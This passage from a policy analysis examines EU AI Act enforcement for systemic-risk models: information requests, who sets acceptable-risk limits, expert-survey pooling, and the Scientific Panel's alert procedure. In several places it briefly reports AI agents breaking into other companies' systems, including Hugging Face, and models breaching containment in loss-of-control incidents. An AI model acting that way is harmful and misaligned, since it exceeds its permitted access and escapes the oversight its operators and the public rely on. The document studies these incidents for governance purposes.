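Companies could rely more on guidelines than on individual decisions. The Court of First Instance accepted in *Alpharma* that the institutions can publish guidelines on how they will use their discretion, and that judges will hold them to those guidelines under the principle of equal treatment. If the Commission announced that it would normally act above a certain level of risk, it would have to treat similar providers alike or explain why it hadn't. That may be one reason for it to be cautious about publishing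 a level before it has handled any cases.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month of getting its powers, sending two sets of information requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety and security: how providers protect their models against human, physical and AI-related threats, involve independent evaluators, and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

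The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the 30 companies to safety and security measures, but Mondaq's account distinguishes the two sets more clearly. Arab48 also reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October. The requests did not establish that anyone had broken the rules.

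Later requests concerned actual incidents. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents.

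According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the companies had to report every case of a model breaching containment and say whether it affected the EU. They also had to explain how they had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result.

A provider has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If it assumed that its models would stay inside a test environment and one gets out, it has to show that it revised its risk estimate or explain why the estimate was still correct. An unconvincing explanation would give the AI Office a good reason to evaluate the model.

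The European Commission's November account mentions no model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk and no common level of unacceptable risk. The only enforcement it describes is requests for information, and it reports no measure under Article 93. Providers of the largest models should enter the regime by notifying the Commission themselves, so the lack of designations means little. The lack of a common risk level is more important because companies still have no public figure to compare with their own. The panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

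Four months is a short time, and not every model is fully subject to the rules yet. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Before the powers took effect, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI was among the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early. So far the Office has acted early by asking questions. This is less than Touzet and her colleagues wanted, but it is a sensible way to begin a case that judges may later review.

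### The case for provider-set criteria

A provider knows things about its model that no authority can easily learn. It has seen the failed tests as well as the successful ones, can inspect the training data, and knows which safeguards its engineers regard as fragile. It can also adjust its criteria for acceptable risk to the model, whereas a single public limit may not suit both a model with restricted access and one that anyone can download.

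Letting providers decide is also faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have reached the company's highest cyber level. The Commission was still reviewing the replies to its August requests after six weeks. If every provider had to wait for a public decision on acceptable risk, the Office would delay releases. A limit that the Office set in haste could also be wrong for every provider at once.

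The Office also has limited staff. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. A team of that size can examine a few companies closely, but it would have trouble writing and updating limits for every risk and every kind of model.

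Public limits also restrict lawful business. Gasiola and colleagues describe the Act's rules for AI systems as a balance between protecting fundamental rights and other legitimate interests, including the freedom to conduct a business. A limit based on weak evidence could keep a useful medical or security tool off the market without making anyone noticeably safer.

Most of these arguments concern who should assess a risk, and they are less persuasive about who should decide whether it is acceptable. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a dam is to fail, but that doesn't entitle the engineer to decide how much danger the village below should live with. The argument that models vary is stronger, because even a legitimate public limit does harm if it doesn't fit the model it applies to.

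### The case for public limits

The argument from legitimacy starts with the people who bear the risk. Patients whose hospital loses its records did not agree to the provider's criteria, and many have never used the model. They can't vote out a company's board, but the European Parliament can hold the Commission to account. In *Pfizer*, the court relied on this parliamentary control to explain why the Commission could exercise public authority and the scientific committee could not. A company's risk committee is not accountable to the public in this way either.

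Gasiola and colleagues regard even the choice of how to quantify risk as political, and their warning about "risk hacking" applies when companies make that choice themselves. Public rules on how to calculate risk would therefore matter even if companies still set their own limits.

A provider has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own model's risk is acceptable. Suppose a model would earn its provider €200 million a year and add €50 million a year to hospitals' expected losses, almost none of which the provider would pay. Even an honest executive could find an optimistic estimate of the risk more convincing. Independent directors and auditors reduce this problem, but the provider still keeps the whole €200 million if it releases the model.

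Equal treatment matters to companies as well as to the public. If two providers have equally dangerous models and only one adds costly identity checks, that provider may lose customers to the other. A common limit would stop companies from competing by accepting more risk. It would also help a cautious executive answer colleagues who point out that a rival has already released a similar model.

The Commission has supported common public standards in principle. In September 2026 it signed a document with a group including Germany and Spain, which Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) summarises. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access. They also want governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, and propose exploring an international institution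 that could bring states together when models pass capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed, so companies there have no matching domestic commitment.

Public authorities also have conflicts of interest. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. A Commission worried about trade could accept risks it would otherwise reject, and it might also be lenient with a European provider to help the industry. But the public can see and challenge a published limit, while it may never learn that a company has relaxed its own.

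An authority that sets limits needs its own evidence, or it will end up repeating what the companies tell it. The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics, made this a central point of their joint statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that Europe must be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.

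The advisers treat safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Lower-risk uses could advance faster, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones would need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. Reversibility is also among the factors that the court allowed institutions to consider in *Alpharma*. The statement is advice, so the Commission can depart from it. More evaluators would help the AI Office check a provider's €50 million estimate, but somebody would still have to decide whether that amount is unacceptable.

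## Why do experts rate the same risks differently, and how are their judgements combined?

Security experts who read the same test results may still give very different estimates of how much a model would add to hospitals' losses. Before the AI Office can use these estimates, it has to find out why they differ and choose how to combine them.

### A survey of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The answers are anonymous so that nobody defers to a famous or forceful colleague.

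Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, along with the written comments, and could change their answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

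For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. An expert who gave 40 points to "substantial", 40 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" would give the risk an average severity of 3.8 out of 5. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts considered the next five years, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

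| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
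| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order of these five risks means little, because their severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other. The intervals show the uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual experts' estimates, which was much wider. Most experts expected "substantial" harm, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe, which is what a regulator would most like to know.

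Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, which is about 200 times the US benchmark for the annual chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Saeri and colleagues conclude that risks this high would be unacceptable under most systems of risk governance.

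Saeri and colleagues also stress that the figures summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of catastrophe from each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The researchers warn against drawing such conclusions because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

All the experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list and twentieth by severity. The experts may worry about things that the severity scale doesn't capture well, or that are in the news.

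### What convergence shows

When answers move closer together between rounds, some experts may have learned a new fact or noticed that they had misread a definition, which is the purpose of the method. But people also move towards the middle because being an outlier is uncomfortable, even anonymously. In this study, 58 experts left before the end, and if people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would converge without anyone changing their mind.

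Unchanged answers are also hard to interpret, because the researchers filled in each expert's earlier ratings to save time, and a busy expert could leave them as they were. The 272 experts had also read each other's comments, so their ratings are not 272 independent pieces of evidence.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues set no test of consensus for severity. For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median (the middle answer) and a certain share to match it exactly. That share is over 60% in the main text but over 50% in the supplement.

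The experts reached consensus on 81% of the questions where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap comes from the scale. If the median is 5 out of 5, at least about half the experts must have chosen 5, and the other answers can only be lower. Around a median of 3, answers can spread in both directions.

### Five sources of disagreement

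Some experts disagree about facts. On the risk that an AI pursues its own goals, one participant thought no released system was advanced enough to have goals of its own, while others considered deceptive abilities well demonstrated. More testing could settle much of this disagreement.

Other experts interpret "catastrophic" differently. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year. That figure falls between the "severe" level, which ends at $10 billion, and the "catastrophic" level, which starts at $100 billion. But $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years, so two experts with the same forecast could choose different levels.

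Another participant asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so they miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the alternative is a blood test those patients can't afford, the formula may add few deaths or none.

Experts who agree on the facts and definitions may still forecast differently. One expert expected that by 2030 models could do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would make sustained attacks on infrastructure possible. Participants also had to guess what "pragmatic mitigations" meant, because the researchers deliberately left the term vague. An expert who imagined strict licensing would expect less harm than one who imagined voluntary pledges.

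Values matter most when experts assign responsibility. One expert compared general-purpose models to knives and argued that if manufacturers bore most of the blame for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives. Another thought cloud companies were highly responsible for discrimination because many developers simply switch on the bias detection that comes with the platform. Saeri and colleagues consider this disagreement largely normative, so more data won't resolve it. Judging severity also involves values, since someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy.

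The result also depends on who is on the panel. Of 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and those who worry about AI were probably more likely to accept. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, though the tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people. The gap comes from both the different panels and the different definitions, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

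The right response depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree about a fact, the AI Office can commission a test. If they mean different things by "catastrophic", the AI Office should rewrite the question, because averaging the answers to two different questions doesn't give an estimate for either question. If they disagree about values, the decision belongs to public institutions, as the EU court held in the antibiotics cases.

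### More agreement about remedies

Experts agreed more about safeguards in an earlier survey. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of systemic risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that sharing information about incidents and security threats would work, and 62–87% agreed that independent audits before release would.

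Support was lower for intolerable-risk thresholds, which the survey described as red lines, set by a third party, that immediately stop development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% of respondents thought they would be effective, depending on the risk. A majority thought so even for discrimination, where thresholds are especially hard to define.

The survey asked participants to assume that measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. This makes agreement easier, because much of the real dispute is about whether regulators can enforce such rules. Only 8% of participants came from industry. The survey also didn't ask how likely each harm was, so someone who sees a 0.1% chance of disaster and someone who sees 20% could both support audits. This helps regulators, who can require an audit before experts agree on the size of the risk.

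### Three estimates and a 5% limit

Comparing experts' estimates with a numerical limit requires combining them into a single figure. Suppose the AI Office treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of serious harm is above 5%, and three experts put that chance at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 1%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 7%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 1.3%. Of these three methods, only the arithmetic mean puts the risk over the limit.

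| Pooling rule | Original estimates | Highest estimate rises to 40% | Lowest estimate falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the three experts is right and the Office has no idea which. The true figure then has a one-in-three chance of being 20%, and that possibility accounts for most of the mean. The median makes sense if extreme answers are usually mistakes. The geometric mean treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally large errors, but it falls to zero if any expert answers zero.

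The percentages in the Delphi study are arithmetic means, so a minority of very worried experts may account for much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

Another Delphi round could also change the outcome. If the lowest estimate rose to 0.5% and the highest fell to 8%, the arithmetic mean would be 3.2% and the model would pass. That would be fine if the expert with the highest estimate had lowered it because they learned something, but not if they had only tired of being in the minority.

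Structured elicitation methods try to prevent such problems with a fixed procedure. Organisers define the quantity to be estimated precisely, train the experts to give probabilities, and ask each of them privately for a best guess and a range. In one version, the Sheffield method, the experts then meet and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. The organisers already know the answers to these questions, which might ask how many hospitals reported ransomware attacks in a given year. For each question, experts give a central estimate and a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. For a well-calibrated expert, the true figure should fall outside the range on about two of 20 questions. Well-calibrated experts who also give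 narrow ranges get more weight, while those who score badly may get none.

In a simplified version of the example, suppose the test gives the lowest estimate 20% of the weight, the middle one 70% and the highest 10%. The weighted average is 2.7%, which is below the limit. If the weights are instead 10%, 60% and 30%, the average is 6.6%.

Cooke's method is attractive because it weights experts by their accuracy instead of their reputation or confidence. It should work reasonably well for common cybercrime, where organisers can write test questions similar to the question they want answered. An expert who answers accurately about past outbreaks, however, may not be much more likely to be right about a kind of biological attack that has never happened.

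The Office should choose a rule for combining the experts' estimates before it sees them, for the same reason that providers must fix their acceptance criteria in advance. It should also keep the individual estimates. It should do both if it pools companies' forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier.

### The Scientific Panel

The Union's own experts on systemic risk sit on the Scientific Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries or the three other countries of the European Economic Area. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, as long as suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

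Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed the Commission to include these national quotas, and doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. All 27 member states ended up with at least one national on the panel. The quotas didn't keep out prominent specialists such as Yoshua Bengio, who is on the list published by the European Commission.

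During their term, panel members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't cover earlier jobs. Members also publish declarations of interest and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

The members are independent of companies, but not necessarily of one another's ideas. Bengio and Matthias Samwald helped to write the Code of Practice, and Markus Anderljung co-wrote the paper that recommends deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. At least four members co-wrote the Delphi study, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. This isn't improper in a small field, but if the panel reaches the same conclusions as the study, its agreement is weaker confirmation than a separate group's would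 be.

The panel has only just begun its work. The special meeting on 9 October 2026 led to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

The panel first met in person on 23 November. According to the European Commission, the members discussed the Code's four specified risks, as well as initial work on evaluations and sociotechnical risks, and could propose their own topics. Concentration of power, which ranked near the top in the Delphi study, isn't listed separately but could come under sociotechnical risks.

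### From suspicion to qualified alert

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. Under Article 90, which Holistic AI's *Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Together with the implementing regulation, this produces the following procedure:

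1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. If they need documents from the provider for one of the panel's tasks, the member leading that task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. At least a third of the panel must agree, which means 20 of 60 members. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request.
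3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. It must name the provider's contact point, describe the facts and give reasons. The panel can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office processes the alert within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.
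6. The Office either closes the alert or decides to use the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. It must inform the AI Board before it acts.
7. If the Office goes ahead, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

The procedure is fast, but the vote doesn't record how likely each member thinks harm is. Suppose 25 members see a 10% chance of serious harm from a model and 35 see a 0.1% chance. The average is 4.2%, which is still high enough to cause concern. If only the 25 worried members voted for an alert, it would fail by six votes. They would still have enough votes to authorise a request for documents, and even three members can ask the chair to seek a public hearing with stakeholders. The legal test is only a "reason to suspect", so a member could vote for an alert while thinking harm is unlikely.

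To protect confidentiality, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see the documents that the Commission obtains from the provider at the panel's request. The other members therefore have to vote without seeing what may be the most important evidence, and rely on their colleagues' account of it.

The Office has to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the implementing regulation doesn't require the Office to give them when it closes an alert. A short explanation would help the panel judge whether the Office disagreed about the facts or considered the risk tolerable. The Commission's accounts of the panel's first months don't mention any qualified alerts.

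### Which warnings come first

The AI Office will also hear about risks from users, researchers and journalists, and it can't investigate everything at once. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates how a regulator's way of sorting reports affects which risks it deals with. Gómez and Fernández Llorca work at the Joint Research Centre, which helps run the Scientific Panel's secretariat.

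In the simulation, a regulator receives an average of 25 reports a month from the public, 12 from organised crowdsourcing projects and five from experts. It can process them in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by balancing priority against coverage of different types of risk. A report's priority score rises with the potential damage multiplied by how easily people encounter or exploit the problem.

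Public reports typically concern common problems with limited damage, while expert reports concern rarer problems that could do much more. Multiplying each source's average values for how common the problems are and for the basic damage scale gives an expert report a score of about 143 (0.29 × 500) and a public report about 71 (0.71 × 100). The simulation then takes the logarithm of these scores, which doesn't change their order, so expert reports usually come first. Each expert report typically takes about four and a half times as much work as a public one.

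Sorting by priority, with or without the balance between risk types, was better at reducing high-impact risks, especially those experts had identified. But it could neglect systemic problems reported by the public. People who get no response may then stop reporting, so the regulator sees even fewer of their concerns and may think the problems have gone away.

Cebrian and colleagues also applied their framework to real data, including more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. But the simulation assumes that experts find more damaging problems, so it can't show that they do, and the advantage of expert reports comes partly from this assumption. The warning about feedback is still plausible. In the recruitment example, each rejected applicant would report a small harm, and the pattern would become visible only if somebody read many such reports together. The AI Office could reserve some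 staff time to read a random sample of public reports, which would also reveal problems that its usual priorities miss.

### Keeping dissent on the record

The implementing regulation has no rule on minority opinions, but the Scientific Panel could promise in its own rules of procedure to publish them. The regulation requires the panel to publish those rules. The panel must also publish its opinions and recommendations, unless these would reveal confidential or strategic information.

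EU food law is stricter. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must include minority opinions when it publishes its scientific panels' opinions. Under Article 30 of the General Food Law, it must also watch for conflicts between its work and that of other scientific bodies. If EFSA disagrees on substance with another EU agency or a national body, the two must resolve the conflict or publish a joint document explaining the contested points and the uncertainties in the data.

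The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and two other bodies disagreed about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings. In 2023, EFSA cut the daily intake it considered safe by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on immune cells in mice. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment questioned whether those effects showed harm to people and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA's method. Each body published a joint document with EFSA on their disagreement. In December 2024, the Commission banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

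A similar rule would suit systemic risk from AI. If the Scientific Panel and a national institute reached different conclusions about a model, a joint document could show whether they had used different tests, expected different attackers or defined serious harm differently. Some details would have to stay confidential, especially those about weapons. The Commission could still act before the scientists agreed, as it did with bisphenol A, but it would know what they disagreed about.

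## Why is it hard for member states to agree on one assessment?

The governments on the AI Board have more reasons to disagree than the members of the Scientific Panel, who speak only for themselves. Governments see different intelligence, have different companies to protect, and run hospitals that are in different condition. The Commission can act against a dangerous model without the agreement of all 27 governments, but it needs them to report threats it can't see and to prepare for attacks that no change to a model will prevent.

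### What member states can and cannot do

Each member state has one seat on the AI Board, whatever its size, and one of the national representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote. Under Article 66 of the Act, the Board can issue opinions on its own initiative and advise the Commission on qualified alerts. In August 2025, the Board and the Commission confirmed that the Code of Practice was adequate. The AI Office has to inform the Board of its enforcement measures but doesn't need the Board's consent.

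Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority can't fine a provider for a poor systemic risk assessment. During the negotiations in November 2023, the presidency of the Council of the European Union argued in a note to the other governments, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), that the new rules for models required a "more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". Without central supervision, each of the 27 member states could have evaluated the same model and reached a different result.

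Governments also gave up some control over the thresholds. To involve member states more closely, the presidency wanted the Commission to update the thresholds through implementing acts, on which a committee of national representatives votes. The final Act instead uses delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself. Governments can stop one only if a qualified majority of them objects in the Council.

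National authorities can ask the AI Office for help. Suppose the Portuguese authority is investigating recruitment software, a high-risk use under the Act, and can't tell whether a bias comes from the software or from the model it is built on. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get the information it needs about the model and still can't, Article 75 lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Under Article 88, the authority can also ask the Commission to use its own powers over the model if the investigation requires it, though the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to agree.

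### The limit set by national security

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Under Article 2, the AI Act doesn't affect this responsibility or cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

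The AI Act still covers a commercial model if an army also uses it. In 2020, in cases about telecommunications data, the Court of Justice held that governments can't set EU law aside merely by invoking national security. National security restricts the evidence available to the AI Office more than it restricts which models the Act covers. Suppose the Dutch intelligence service learns that a hostile state is using a model to look for flaws in power grid software. The service may warn the AI Office, tell a few allies or keep quiet to protect its source. The Office can test whether the model finds such flaws, but without the warning it has to guess how many capable attackers are looking for them.

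The 2023 draft listed "risks to national security" in its definition of systemic risk, but the adopted text refers to "public security" instead. A plausible reason for the change is that public security is a familiar concept in internal-market law, while the treaty leaves national security to member states. An attack on a power grid could threaten both, so a national government and the Commission could each have good grounds to assess the risk, using different evidence.

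### Where the differences come from

Member states depend on AI to different extents. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. A defect that spread through business software would therefore probably hit Finland harder than the EU as a whole. Not every risk depends on a country's own use of AI, because criminals can use it to attack a hospital that doesn't.

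For such attacks, local defences matter more. In the invented hospital example, a new model raised the attackers' success rate from 1% to 1.5%. If two countries each face 40 attacks a year, each can expect 0.2 extra successful ones. If one country has good backups and loses €5 million per successful attack, its expected loss rises by €1 million a year, while a country that loses €50 million per successful attack can expect to lose an extra €10 million. Their governments could therefore accept the same test of the model and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

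Member states also differ in technical capacity. Sixteen missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing an authority under the Act, according to a Politico article that mitk.am published in Armenian in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary had still not chosen one, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions. These authorities will supervise AI systems, so the delay is only indirect evidence about a country's ability to test models. France has a national institute for evaluating AI. It was the only member state among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, though the Commission represents the Union there.

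Testing is also getting harder. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that evaluating the most advanced models takes a lot of expertise and enough time. Few small countries could probably manage that alone. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, wants a central EU authority to oversee AI. She said so after the Commission criticised Estonia for its delays, so the proposal may partly be a way out of an awkward position, but it also makes sense for a country of 1.4 million people.

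Sharing intelligence requires trust, and governments don't trust one another equally. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *AfD και Ουγγαρία στο μικροσκόπιο* (2026) reported in March that EU countries were meeting in smaller groups because they feared that "less reliable" governments were leaking to Russia. They suspected Hungary, then led by Viktor Orbán, but its foreign minister dismissed the allegation as fake news. Orbán has since lost an election. Slovenske novice's *Razkrita madžarska vohunska mreža v EU* reports that a Commission inquiry found that Hungarian intelligence officers in Brussels had tried to recruit EU officials. As far as the Commission knows, this stopped in 2016 and caused no serious security breach.

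These cases weren't about AI models, but they suggest that an intelligence service would give the AI Board a general warning at most, even if it had details of an attack, because every government has a seat on the Board.

Member states also have different industrial interests. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and argued instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". France was home to Mistral AI and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's few developers of large models. No government says that it rates a risk lower to protect a company, so the motive is an inference. But the interest is clear enough, because strict rules burden a country that has a developer more than one that only buys models. After the leaders' meeting in November 2026, President Macron called on Europe to give its own companies "their first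 big contracts", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). He had also organised an international declaration on AI safety that week, so promoting a national champion doesn't rule out taking the risks seriously.

Differences in risk tolerance are the hardest to document, because governments rarely publish how much risk they would accept. Nuclear power suggests they exist. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, although both had access to the same research on accidents. For AI, the evidence is thin. *Brüsszeli csavar* (2026), published in Magyar Nemzet, a Hungarian newspaper close to Orbán's party, says that Sweden and Belgium want lighter regulation and that Germany wants AI to be easier to use in industry. Even if this is accurate, a government may want lighter rules because it thinks the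 risk is small, not because it would tolerate a large one.

### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. The draft agenda for the AI Board's mid-September meeting then included a "technical briefing" by the Commission on recent incidents, according to reporter.gr, which cites Politico. National representatives could ask questions at the briefing, but it would not be a joint assessment.

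Hungary's new government made more concrete proposals in October. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the government wanted a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model. It also wanted a team of independent evaluators who had already passed security checks. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* adds that the evaluators would have to be present in frontier developers' laboratories.

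Vetted evaluators could ease the secrecy problem. An intelligence service might describe an attacker's methods to five people with clearance even if it would never share them with 26 other governments. The evaluators could then build those methods into a test and report only whether the model helped. Hungary's contact points would be useful once an AI agent has already escaped control and the AI Office needs to know whom to call in each member state. Hungary had not yet chosen its own authority under the Act.

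In a joint letter before the leaders met in November, Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models. They also wanted investment in European frontier models, which they saw as the basis for Europe's influence over the technology. Their request fits with Hungary's, because contact points are of little use without a plan for what to do once they are contacted.

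EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that they discussed funding for European models, dependence on foreign suppliers, fundamental rights, elections and cybersecurity. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said public trust depends on clear oversight and that the leaders would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. According to Philenews, the meeting produced specific announcements but no complete and binding roadmap.

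The digital ministers' priorities still differed on 1 December. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's minister wanted the EU to speak with one voice and start an international agreement, while France's wanted Europe to help shape the safety framework. Pakosta stressed AI propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's representative asked for investment and automated responses to cyberattacks, and Germany's minister said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models. These priorities are compatible, but they compete for the same money and attention.

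### Who joined the Paris call

Macron's declaration came out on 9 November, four days before the Dublin meeting. BetaKit lists six countries that signed it, including EU members Finland, France and the Netherlands, along with Bahrain, Canada and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, but Japan isn't on the Canadian prime minister's list of signatories, which appears in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

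In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), evaluations would pay particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. These are three of the Code's four specified risks; the fourth, harmful manipulation, is not listed. The signatories also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents.

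A shared format could help member states compare results, but the commitments are voluntary. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions. Al Bayan points out that the list of participants included no official EU representative, which is odd because the Commission already enforces binding rules on the same subject.

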